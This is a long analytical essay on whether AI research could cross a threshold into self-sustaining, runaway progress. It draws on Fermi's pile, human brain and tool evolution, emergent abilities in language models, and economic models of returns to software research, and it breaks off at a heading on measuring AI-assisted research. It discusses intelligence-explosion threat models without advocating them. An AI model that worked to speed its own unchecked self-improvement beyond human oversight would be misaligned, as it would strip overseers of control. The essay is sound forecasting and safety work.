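Five steps without a crossing rule out half of the places where the threshold could have been, so the probability that there is one falls from 50% to 33%. But that 33% is spread over half as many places, so the chance that the next step crosses the threshold rises from 5% to 6.7%. The uneventful record is evidence against a threshold but a poor reason to relax about the next step. Whether the danger of the next step rises or falls depends on whether one assumes a fixed threshold or repeated trials, and the record alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

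The example also assumes that progress just before the threshold looks the same as progress far from it. That was not true of Fermi's pile, and advocates of the continuity view do not expect it to be true of AI. Suppose instead that four times out of five a threshold would produce a visible sign one step in advance, and that there are no false alarms. After five steps with no sign, the chance that the next step crosses the threshold is 1.4%, and the chance that there is a threshold somewhere ahead is about 30%. With these invented numbers, the absence of a fairly reliable warning sign cuts the immediate risk almost fivefold but barely changes the longer-term risk. To use the lower figure for AI, somebody would have to say in advance what the sign is and show that people are looking for it.

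## What the step from apes to humans shows

Proponents of the threshold argument cite human evolution as well as uranium piles. Fossil skulls and stone tools roughly show what changed in human ancestors and when. Proponents infer from this evidence that modest changes to a brain can enormously change an animal's abilities.

### Brains and tools over seven million years

*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* dates the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to about 7.4 million years ago. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins (species on the human side of that split) had brains of around 350 millilitres, somewhat smaller than those of living great apes, and *Homo sapiens* averaged 1,499 millilitres at its peak.

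In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2013) compares the number of neurons in different species' brains. Her laboratory broke brain tissue down into a suspension and counted the cell nuclei. Human brains averaged 86 billion neurons, and she estimates from brain size that chimpanzees have 28 billion. A rodent with a brain as heavy as a human's would have only about 12 billion, because a rodent brain has to grow 35-fold to hold ten times as many neurons, while a primate brain has to grow only about tenfold. The human brain has the number of neurons expected for a primate brain of its size, so she calls it a scaled-up primate brain.

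Stone tools changed later than brains did. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps in making stone tools from different periods. To estimate how many steps an individual could manage without building on the work of earlier generations, they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, attempts by people with no experience of chipping stone, and flakes struck at random. The table combines the ranges in ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) with Herculano-Houzel's estimates of neuron numbers, which assume that extinct hominins followed the primate rule.

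| Period | Estimated neurons | Steps in making a stone tool |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 27–35 billion (*Australopithecus* and close relatives) | 1–6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 62 billion (*Homo erectus*) | 4–7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 76–90 billion (*Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals, modern humans) | 5–18 |

Only the tools in the last row are significantly more complex than the baseline. Paige and Perreault conclude that by about 600,000 years ago hominins relied on cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to inherited skills until nobody could invent them alone. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest evidence of it at roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago, partly because experiments suggest that people struggle to learn to make some tools of that age, such as stone-tipped spears, just by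 watching.

This record gives the threshold argument some support. Someone who plotted only the number of steps would have seen it rise slowly, from 1–6 to 4–7 over more than a million years, and would have had little reason to expect 18. Brain size would have been a better warning, since the number of neurons roughly doubled before the tools changed much.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the growth of hominin brains as gradual, but researchers disagree about how even it was. Gingerich's *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (2022) combined fourteen earlier studies and found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with little change before and between them. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skulls,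 separating changes within species from differences between species. It found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in more recent ones. On both accounts, brains were growing quickly when tools became more complex. Püschel and colleagues say the acceleration is consistent with positive feedback, for example between brain size and culture.

### How culture could have a threshold

A simple model can explain why culture might stay flat for a long time and then build up. If a group invents one new skill per generation and each existing skill has a probability p of surviving into the next, the number of skills settles at 1/(1 − p), just as the neutron level settles in a sub-critical pile. That is 10 skills if p is 90%, 20 if it is 95% and 100 if it is 99%, so a small improvement in copying matters more when copying is already good. The biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland reached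 a similar conclusion from computer simulations.

This version has no sharp threshold, but one appears if existing skills help people to invent others. If each skill leads to an average of 0.02 new ones per generation, the multiplication factor k is p + 0.02. The number of skills settles at about 33 when p is 95% and at 100 when p is 97%, but it grows without limit when p is above 98%. At 98.5% it doubles every 139 generations, or about 3,500 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Gingerich sorted skulls into intervals of 100,000 years, which could easily hide the approach to such a threshold, whereas researchers can test AI systems every month.

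Population size can also create a threshold. In a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, everybody tries to copy the most skilled member of the group. Most fall short, by an average amount that depends on how hard the skill is, but a lucky few do better than the person they copied, and a larger group has more lucky learners. With α for the difficulty of copying, β for the spread in results and N for the number of learners, average skill changes in each generation by

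−α + β(ln N + 0.577).

The skill improves only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 83 people if α is five times β and about 616 if α is seven times β. A group of 100 would therefore keep improving at the easier skill while losing the harder one. Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost some technologies after rising seas cut them off from Australia. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* instead defines a complex skill as one whose parts depend closely on each other, and finds that population size matters much less under that definition.

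The archaeological evidence fits the idea of a threshold only loosely. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, checked the dates of African sites of the Oldowan, an early stone technology, and found no gap long enough to suggest that hominins forgot how to make tools. The model predicts this when copying is good enough to preserve skills but not to build them up. Hominins could also have left the same record by reinventing these simple tools whenever they forgot them.

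Growth after the supposed threshold doesn't look like a runaway. The last 600,000 years contain about 24,000 generations, enough for the example with p at 98.5% to double more than 170 times. Yet the largest number of steps in making a stone tool rose only from 7 to 18. Steps are not the same as skills, so the comparison is crude, but something, perhaps small populations or scarce food, must have kept k close to 1. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so hominins went without it for about 98% of the time since cumulative culture appeared. If cumulative culture is the threshold, human evolution shows that growth can stay slow for a very long time after a threshold is crossed.

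### Steady returns and a sudden jump

Yudkowsky's writings use human evolution as evidence for two different claims. The 2013 paper stresses how steadily intelligence improved, to argue that self-improving AI would not run into sharply diminishing returns. The 2021 debate and the 2025 supplement stress how suddenly the results appeared, to argue that a slightly weaker system can have far less impact.

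To support the claim about steady returns, Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence had become much harder to improve as it rose, other species should have had time to catch up with the leader. He gave the example of poison, which millions of species use without any one of them being so far ahead that it dominates the others. Humans have no such near rivals in intelligence. He also cited the mathematics of natural selection. A mutation that raises its bearer's average number of offspring by a small fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. So if each improvement in intelligence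 had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, evolution would have nearly stopped.

Yudkowsky noted an exception. If hominins competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, slightly more intelligent hominins could have had many more offspring, which would not be evidence of how hard intelligence is to improve. He also thought selection for intelligence had probably intensified over time, which would make progress look faster than it would have under constant pressure. The acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found is therefore only weak evidence of increasing returns. A feedback between brains and culture would itself have strengthened selection for larger brains.

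Yudkowsky drew a fairly specific prediction from the steady record. If engineers took eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them need another ninety to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer to get to *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans. This prediction does not require a threshold, and it uses a long record of past progress as a guide to what comes next. But it extrapolates how hard it is to improve a mind rather than the growth curve, so it is compatible with his distrust of curves like METR's.

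His account of what changed in the brain has also shifted in emphasis. In 2013 he considered most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that it lay in how the brain processes information. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says the main difference in gross anatomy is that human brains are three or four times larger, and describes humans as running "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware". Both statements can be true, since the 2013 paper also observed that human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains. But if size made the difference, AI developers might cross the threshold by enlarging an existing model, though they met no such threshold between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If algorithms made the difference, the decisive change could be a new design, so the lack of a threshold between those models is much weaker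 evidence against one.

Yudkowsky favoured algorithms because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus* had been enough, he argued, evolution would have taken a much shorter route to humans. Herculano-Houzel's work suggests that brains may instead have grown slowly because hominins couldn't feed larger ones, however useful they would have been. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that hominins have added since an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain need about 360 kilocalories a day, which great apes probably couldn't get from their diet. She suggests that cooking made the extra energy available.

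Other evidence suggests that brain size does not fully explain the difference between apes and humans. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that *Homo floresiensis*, a species that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of only about 430 cubic centimetres. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews studies showing that the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, can differ twofold or more between modern humans. People with relatively few are still much more like other people than like chimpanzees. These cases make it unlikely that human abilities appear suddenly once a brain reaches a particular number of neurons.

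### What evolution was selecting for

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the chimpanzee comparison at length in 2021. Christiano argues that natural selection favours traits that raise the number of surviving offspring, rather than usefulness. It does not select for benefits to distant descendants, and it does little to reward an individual for teaching others, even when the whole group benefits. The ability to build a civilisation was a side effect, and side effects can change suddenly while the thing being selected for changes slowly. Christiano points out that features of human technology also change abruptly when nobody is working on them. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to improve more steadily.

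He adds that the probability of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose natural selection had a 50% chance of producing an abrupt human jump as a side effect, even if intelligence has no thresholds of its own. The jump can then be at most twice as likely if intelligence does have thresholds, so someone who began at even odds should move to no more than 2 to 1 in favor of thresholds. If the chance was only 20%, the limit is 5 to 1. The size of the gap between chimpanzees and humans does not raise this limit.

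Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when people optimise directly for general ability, and that training today's neural networks favours gradual progress a little more than evolution did. But he thought the human case was still evidence about which minds are possible. Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes at a time, yet it produced an animal that could handle nuclear physics and metallurgy without selecting for either. He concluded that some fairly small addition to an ape's brain must open up many fields at once. He accused Christiano of noting that circumstances differ and then returning to smooth progress as the default, without saying what the human data imply after correcting for the difference.

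Yudkowsky is right that the human case shows such a path exists. It doesn't follow that AI developers will find this path before slower ones, because they search differently from evolution and keep every partial success that customers will pay for. The addition was also not very small, since it roughly tripled the number of neurons over seven million years. The gap between humans and living apes is wider than any step evolution took, because the intermediate species are extinct. One of them, *Homo erectus*, had about 62 billion neurons and made tools somewhat beyond an ape's. But these species had little impact on the world, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that having most of the technology need not bring even a tenth of the effect.

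In 2020, Richard Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims. He gave a 50% chance that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along, and a 30% chance that AI developers will avoid similar oversights. His doubt about the first claim came partly from considering why chimpanzees lack anything like language. He gave 40% to the explanation that culture isn't much use until a species is nearly human in other respects, and 15% to the explanation that cultural skills are too complicated to evolve quickly. He gave the remaining 45% to the explanation that best fits Christiano's view, which is that selection neglected a useful ability because language needs both a speaker and a listener, and neither can be sure that the other will be honest or reciprocate.

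Ngo was more sceptical about developers. He pointed out that AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Researchers may be overlooking something equally valuable today, and if computing power keeps growing in the meantime, discovering it later could have a larger effect. Developers also train AI on whatever they can measure and hope that general ability follows, so they could end up selecting for the wrong thing, much as evolution did. One reader objected that Ngo was comparing how clever evolution and developers are, while Christiano's argument is about what each selects for. Even a clumsy developer who kept the most useful system each time would tend to make gradual progress in usefulness.

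Another reader multiplied Ngo's probabilities for the two claims in Christiano's reply. If the reply needs both claims and they are independent, it has only a 15% chance of holding, so the reader asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that an argument this far from the original question leaves out most of what matters, and that at each step he became less sure they were arguing about the right thing. His caution seems reasonable, because refuting Christiano's reply would restore the chimpanzee comparison as evidence about AI, but not as strong evidence. Since then, developers have also moved in the direction Christiano expected, by training models directly on paid work such as programming.

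### Individual brains, culture and models trained on human text

Humans have better brains than chimpanzees, but they are also more numerous and communicate better. Yudkowsky accepted in 2013 that the moon landing therefore exaggerates the difference between one human mind and one chimpanzee mind. The more someone attributes human achievements to writing and large populations, the less they can attribute to better brains.

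The rest of the record suggests that a large share of humans' advantage over apes comes from culture. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and spent most of the time since then hunting and gathering, as Neanderthals did. The people who reached the moon had brains much like those of the people who made stone spears. But a chimpanzee that grows up among people does not learn algebra, so individual ability must have been necessary too.

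If humans' main gain over apes came from being able to accumulate knowledge, humans may already have that gain, and AI could not gain as much by crossing the same threshold. Yudkowsky replied that humans might be only 1% of the way past the threshold, because people cannot transfer a complete skill from one mind to another, whereas thousands of copies of an AI could. He admitted that the first 1% might be worth more than the other 99%. But he noted that printing seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which is hard to explain with a single threshold. He was extremely sceptical that all the large thresholds lie in the past.

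Language models complicate this comparison because, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede, the models had some knowledge of language and science from the start. If culture explains the human jump, early language models may already have received much of culture's benefit, and one would expect smooth progress since then.

The model of copying skills suggests a possible exception. Developers can copy a trained AI system perfectly, but what the system discovers during a conversation is usually lost unless somebody saves it. In the model, p is therefore high for what AI learns in training and low for what it discovers later. A reliable way for AI systems to keep and share their discoveries could raise p sharply, which is a better reason to take long-term memory seriously as a missing piece than the size of the human brain is. The change could still be gradual, because some AI systems already write notes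 to use in later sessions, and developers train new systems partly on what earlier ones produced. Researchers could measure the share of useful discoveries that survive from one system to the next.

If individual ability explains most of the human jump, a model trained on text might have learned the results of human thinking without the ability that produced them. A later design with that ability could also start with the same text. Hominins took hundreds of thousands of years to get from cumulative culture to science, largely because they had to make every discovery themselves. An AI with the same ability would not have to repeat that work, so its jump could be much faster. This version of the comparison most favours an abrupt takeoff, but it assumes that current models lack an important ability which a later one will gain all at once.

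### Whether larger models gain abilities suddenly

Researchers have looked directly for sudden new abilities in trained models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and the score jumped at 13 billion.

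Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, at 90% it scores 59%, and at 98% it scores 90%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the arithmetic scores rose gradually. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

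This reply explains much of the mystery, but users may still experience a steady improvement as a sudden one, because a sum with one wrong digit is usually useless. The reply supports the continuity view on whether there would be warning, since anyone who had tracked accuracy per digit would have seen the jump coming.

Some abilities do appear suddenly while a network is training. A small network learning to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, can memorise its examples but fail on all others, then much later start getting new ones right. Researchers call this "grokking". In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did its sums and used this to measure how much of the method it had built up. Their measures changed gradually well before the score on new examples jumped. But the researchers had to understand the method before they could construct the measures,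 so Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably cite grokking for their side too.

More recent work suggests that chance plays a part. In a 2025 paper, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained the same small models many times from different random starting points, on tasks such as handling longer inputs than those in training. On some tasks, runs tended to either succeed or fail, with few in between, and the probability of success changed smoothly with scale. Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough even if the average over many runs changed steadily. Companies cannot afford to train their largest models dozens of times, so a change that is smooth on average could still surprise them.

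These results all concern particular skills, whereas the comparison with apes is about many abilities arriving together. In the examples that Wei and colleagues collected, abilities did not arrive together. They appeared at widely different model sizes, and often at different sizes in different families of models. If a core of generality had switched on in one of those models, many unrelated scores should have jumped at once. The models were much smaller and weaker than today's, so the examples don't prove that a later model couldn't behave that way, but they do suggest that sudden gains in single skills are poor evidence for a general threshold.

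## Where models of AI research place the threshold

Economists treat AI research as a kind of production, in which effort goes in and better software comes out, without addressing what general ability consists of. They ask whether better software could add enough effort to speed up the next round of improvement. Their models replace the multiplication factor with a ratio that people can estimate from past data, so the models are a good test of the claim that nobody can measure how close AI is to a threshold.

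### The growth equation and r

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Let S be the level of AI software, measured for example by how much work a program can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Software then improves at the rate

growth rate of S = E^λ × S^(−β).

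The exponent λ measures the returns to more effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, and if λ is lower, the pace less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of constant size makes progress half as fast each time software doubles.

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. Software efficiency can still grow at a steady rate if the extra effort offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. That rate is r times the growth rate of effort, where r = λ/β is the returns to software research, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

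If AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. Replacing E with S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). As software improves, this rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1 and falls if r is below 1. When λ is 1, r equals the exponent a in the folding-in example.

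Discoveries don't get lost the way neutrons do, so software would keep improving with r below 1, but more and more slowly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses 4.5 months as the recent doubling time of software efficiency. Suppose software is improving at that pace when AI takes over the research, with β = 1 and r = 0.8. After five years it would be about 190 times as efficient, compared with about 10,000 times if the pace had held.

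As in the folding-in example, one cannot infer r from a smooth progress curve without also measuring research effort. If AI software doubles in efficiency every year, r is 2 if research effort doubles every two years and 0.5 if it doubles every six months. After full automation, progress would accelerate in the first case and slow in the second.

### When AI does only part of the research

The same equation can describe partial automation. As an illustration, let research effort be

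E = H^(1−f) × S^f,

where H is a fixed amount of human work and f is the share of research that AI does. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λf−β), so progress accelerates only if f is above 1/r. With r = 2, AI has to do more than half of the research. With r = 1.25, it has to do more than 80%. With r = 0.8 the formula asks for more than 125%, so even full automation would not be enough.

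In practice companies keep hiring, so software progress speeds up before f reaches the threshold. If human effort grows steadily, the growth rate of software settles at (1 − f)/(1 − rf) times what it would be without AI. For r = 1.25, that is 1.2 times at f = 0.4, 1.6 times at f = 0.6 and 4 times at f = 0.75. The formula resembles the one for the neutron level in a sub-critical pile, with rf in place of k. The pace takes longer to settle as rf approaches 1, just as the neutron level does as k approaches 1. If automation spread quickly, the measured pace would therefore lag behind the formula's value.

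The illustration favors AI by assuming that extra AI work can make up for any shortage of human work. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects that assumption, pointing out that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, the tasks that AI cannot do limit how much automating the others can raise research output. On his central figures, automating half of all research tasks could never raise output more than about sixfold, and automating 90% could never raise it more than about 370-fold, however many AI researchers a company ran.

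Progress in this model therefore cannot keep accelerating if the share of automated tasks stays fixed. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough and also become cheaper to run fast enough, and doing better on one does not make up for falling short on the other.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return, similar to r, that must exceed 1. For the spread of automation, he combines METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete with the spread of human completion times on METR's tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do until then, which gives a return of 3.45. For the falling cost of running AI, the return is only 1.07.

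He then varied the inputs at random within the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 trials. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges that he chose to span the evidence. Knowing exactly how fast AI gets cheaper to run would remove 45% of the variation in the outcome, while knowing exactly how fast METR's curve rises would remove almost none. This supports the weak version of the threshold argument, because METR's curve, which is at the centre of the dispute, is a poor guide to whether progress would accelerate. It also suggests that the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run is a better thing to measure.

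### How fast progress would change near the threshold

Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. The table below uses the earlier, simpler illustration, with r = 1.25, β = 1 and a fixed amount of human work. Software starts out doubling every 4.5 months.

| Share of research that AI does | Change in pace with each doubling of software | Time until the pace is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
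| 78% | −1.7% | never |
| 80% (threshold) | none | never |
| 82% | +1.7% | 19 years |
| 90% | +9% | 3.9 years |
| 100% | +19% | 1.9 years |

An observer would struggle for years to tell 78% from 82%. Takeoff is abrupt only well above the threshold. With r = 2 and full automation, the pace would rise tenfold in about six months. Even then, the speed also depends on β. If r is 2 but β is 0.5, the tenfold rise takes about a year. Someone who knew only r could locate the threshold but not tell how much time there would be beyond it, just as Fermi could use his inverse plot to predict the critical layer but not the speed of the reaction.

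The later stages are much quicker than the early ones. In the bottom row of the table, the pace takes 23 months to rise tenfold, and the formula then gives an infinite speed less than three months later. No real process would reach infinite speed, because software must eventually hit physical limits that push r below 1. But if those limits are distant, a long and fairly mild acceleration could end in a very fast one. By then, the pace would have been measurably rising for nearly two years.

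A rapid rise in f is the other route to an abrupt takeoff. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power as today's systems. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. If the AI workforce is 1,000 times as large as the human one and λ is 1.25, raising f from 80% to 90% doubles research effort at once and makes progress about 2.4 times faster. Going straight from 80% to 100% makes it about 5.6 times faster. These speedups don't require feedback. Christiano conceded that such a jump would follow if companies kept AI out of research and then suddenly let it in.

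Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, therefore treats the initial speed-up from full automation separately from r. A large speed-up can produce a burst of progress even when r is too low to sustain it. If r = 0.8 and β = 1 again, and automation makes progress ten times faster at first, the pace would fall to about twice today's within a year, but during that year AI would make about four years' worth of progress at today's rate. So takeoff could begin quickly even if r never crosses the threshold of 1, and it could stay slow for years after r does.

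### Published estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This requires good records of both, which are rare. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, identifies the chess program Stockfish as one of the few cases with such records. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) applies the method to several areas of AI, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, covers three areas. The table draws on figures collected by Tadepalli and Chan and colleagues, and its ranges are not all of the same statistical kind.

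| Source | Software studied | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
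| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The best-documented program, a chess program, has the lowest estimate, although chess may be a poor guide to AI research.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly software progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. The calculation assumes full automation from the start and no shortage of chips or data.

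The result depends heavily on how software progress is measured. Tadepalli pools four measures, including the falling cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test and the falling amount of computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard. Dividing each by his figure for the growth of research staff gives an r of about 1.4 for running cost and about 1.2 for training. A third measure, for image recognition, gives 1.1.

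The fourth estimate, about 0.1, comes from a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. Between 2012 and 2023 these innovations made training about 6,930 times more efficient, but only a 2.6-fold gain came from changes whose benefit doesn't depend on the scale of training. If software progress has mostly been a way of making good use of ever more computing power, estimates from the past two decades may be of little use for predicting a loop that runs on a fixed supply of chips.

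Chan and colleagues accept that this could make the existing estimates too high, but they also give reasons why the estimates could be too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, such as teaching it to use tools. The estimates may also give too little weight to ability, since many mediocre researchers might never match one genius. Errors in measuring effort could push r either way. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields.

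The formal presentation can make these numbers look firmer than they are. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong complained that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses from five laboratory employees. The reader still thought crude estimates were worth sharing as long as everyone remembered how crude they were. That seems right for every row of the table.

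### Whether experiments and chips limit the loop

AI researchers need time to think of ideas and chips to test them. If a company had a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of them might be waiting for experiments to finish. The pace of research would then depend on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power in AI research, and got opposite answers from two models. In their main model, the two replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips would not stop the loop. Their second model accounts for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the largest training runs. In that model, researchers and computing power work in nearly fixed proportions, so extra AI researchers achieve little without extra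 chips. Whitfill and Wu say limited data, especially on research computing and wages, restricts what either result can establish.

A technical note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes an intermediate assumption. It combines thinking with physical inputs and gives thinking a weight of about 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending. If the physical inputs stay fixed, they slow the loop just as the fixed human work does in the partial-automation example, and acceleration requires r to be above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Of the central estimates in the table, only the one for language models is clearly above that.

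In their online summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson respond to the worry about chips by pointing out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. As software improves, the same chips can run more experiments, so the shortage would ease.

This works if experiments can stay the same size. Suppose instead that an experiment is informative only if it is about as large as the company's biggest training run, and that the company has enough computing power for 100 such experiments a year. A better algorithm reduces the computing power the old experiments need, but the company also uses it to build a more capable model with the same chips. Testing ideas for that model takes as much computing power as before, so the company can still run only 100 experiments a year. Chan and colleagues likewise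 observe in a note that efficiency gains help research and training in equal proportion and so do not remove the bottleneck by themselves.

The crux is therefore whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do it. But many past innovations helped much more at large scale than at small, so small tests may mislead. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask for more data. Tadepalli's model does not settle the question either, because it omits experimental computing power, which he describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

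If chips did limit the software loop, AI could still help to design and manufacture more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* uses qualitative reasoning to give rough odds that each of three loops would sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The chip production loop is also the slowest, because it requires building factories, and so it resembles the delayed neutrons in Yudkowsky's comparison with the pile.

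Models that include these wider loops can still produce very fast growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years, and bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation spread fast enough. Infinite growth only marks where the model has to break down, but the run-up lasts years, far longer than the days to months of an abrupt takeoff.

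The time taken by one trip around the feedback loop may be the limit that matters most for how abrupt takeoff is. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the "generation time". He shows that, however large the improvements become, growth cannot run off to infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The standard equation leaves out this limit because it assumes that each improvement feeds back at once.

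In Chan and colleagues' example, software doubles about every two weeks when progress is ten times faster, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Each new model would have to be about 100 times better than the last to keep up. Developers could get around this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how far that can go. Growth could still be faster than exponential if the generation time were fixed, but an observer would know the minimum time between generations.

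### What the models give each side

The models support the existence of a threshold. Once AI did enough of the research, progress would accelerate without further growth in human effort for many plausible values of λ and β, but not for many others. The models also support the proponents' distrust of simple extrapolation, because very different values of r fit the same smooth curve.

These models count against the strong version of the threshold argument, though. λ and β have the same values on both sides of the threshold, so progress before it is evidence about progress after it, provided that somebody measures research effort as well as results. Every published estimate of r comes from the years before the threshold. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how far AI can speed up a field of research: the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is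 at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. All three have values today. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say the strength of the loop as it approaches 1 is arguably the most important thing to track.

Proponents can object that the models assume what is in dispute. An equation with constant λ and β does not account for a core of generality or a new design that works far better than the old ones. In the partial-automation example, either would appear as a sudden jump in f or S, which the equation cannot predict. Ord adds that most of these models describe AI becoming cheaper to run rather than more intelligent, and so may understate what could happen. Nobody has tested the equation at the speeds in question, and economists have mostly checked it against fields that grow by a few percent a year.

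These objections are good reasons to doubt that takeoff would follow the equation closely. They give less support to the claim that runaway feedback would arrive without warning, because a jump from a new design would be a different threshold from the one at r = 1. A lack of data is currently the main obstacle to predicting the r = 1 threshold. Companies know how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, but they publish little of it. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report these figures. Tadepalli's results suggest starting with how quickly the leading models are getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Current estimates of that rate differ about tenfold.

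## What measurements of AI-assisted research show so far

Economists' models can locate the point where AI research would start to sustain itself, but only if we know how much AI already adds to that research. By July 2026, AI companies had been releasing useful data on this for half a year (METR, 2026). The data cover how much of the work AI does, how much faster people work with its help, and how much faster the resulting models improve, but none of these is the multiplication factor, k.

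Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project, and AI does 80% of the coding. The project then takes 24% less time, so the uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up the research) is only about 1.3. Whether AI progress becomes self-sustaining depends on how much the uplift rises with the next model and how much of that model's improvement comes from the current uplift.

### The share of the work that AI does

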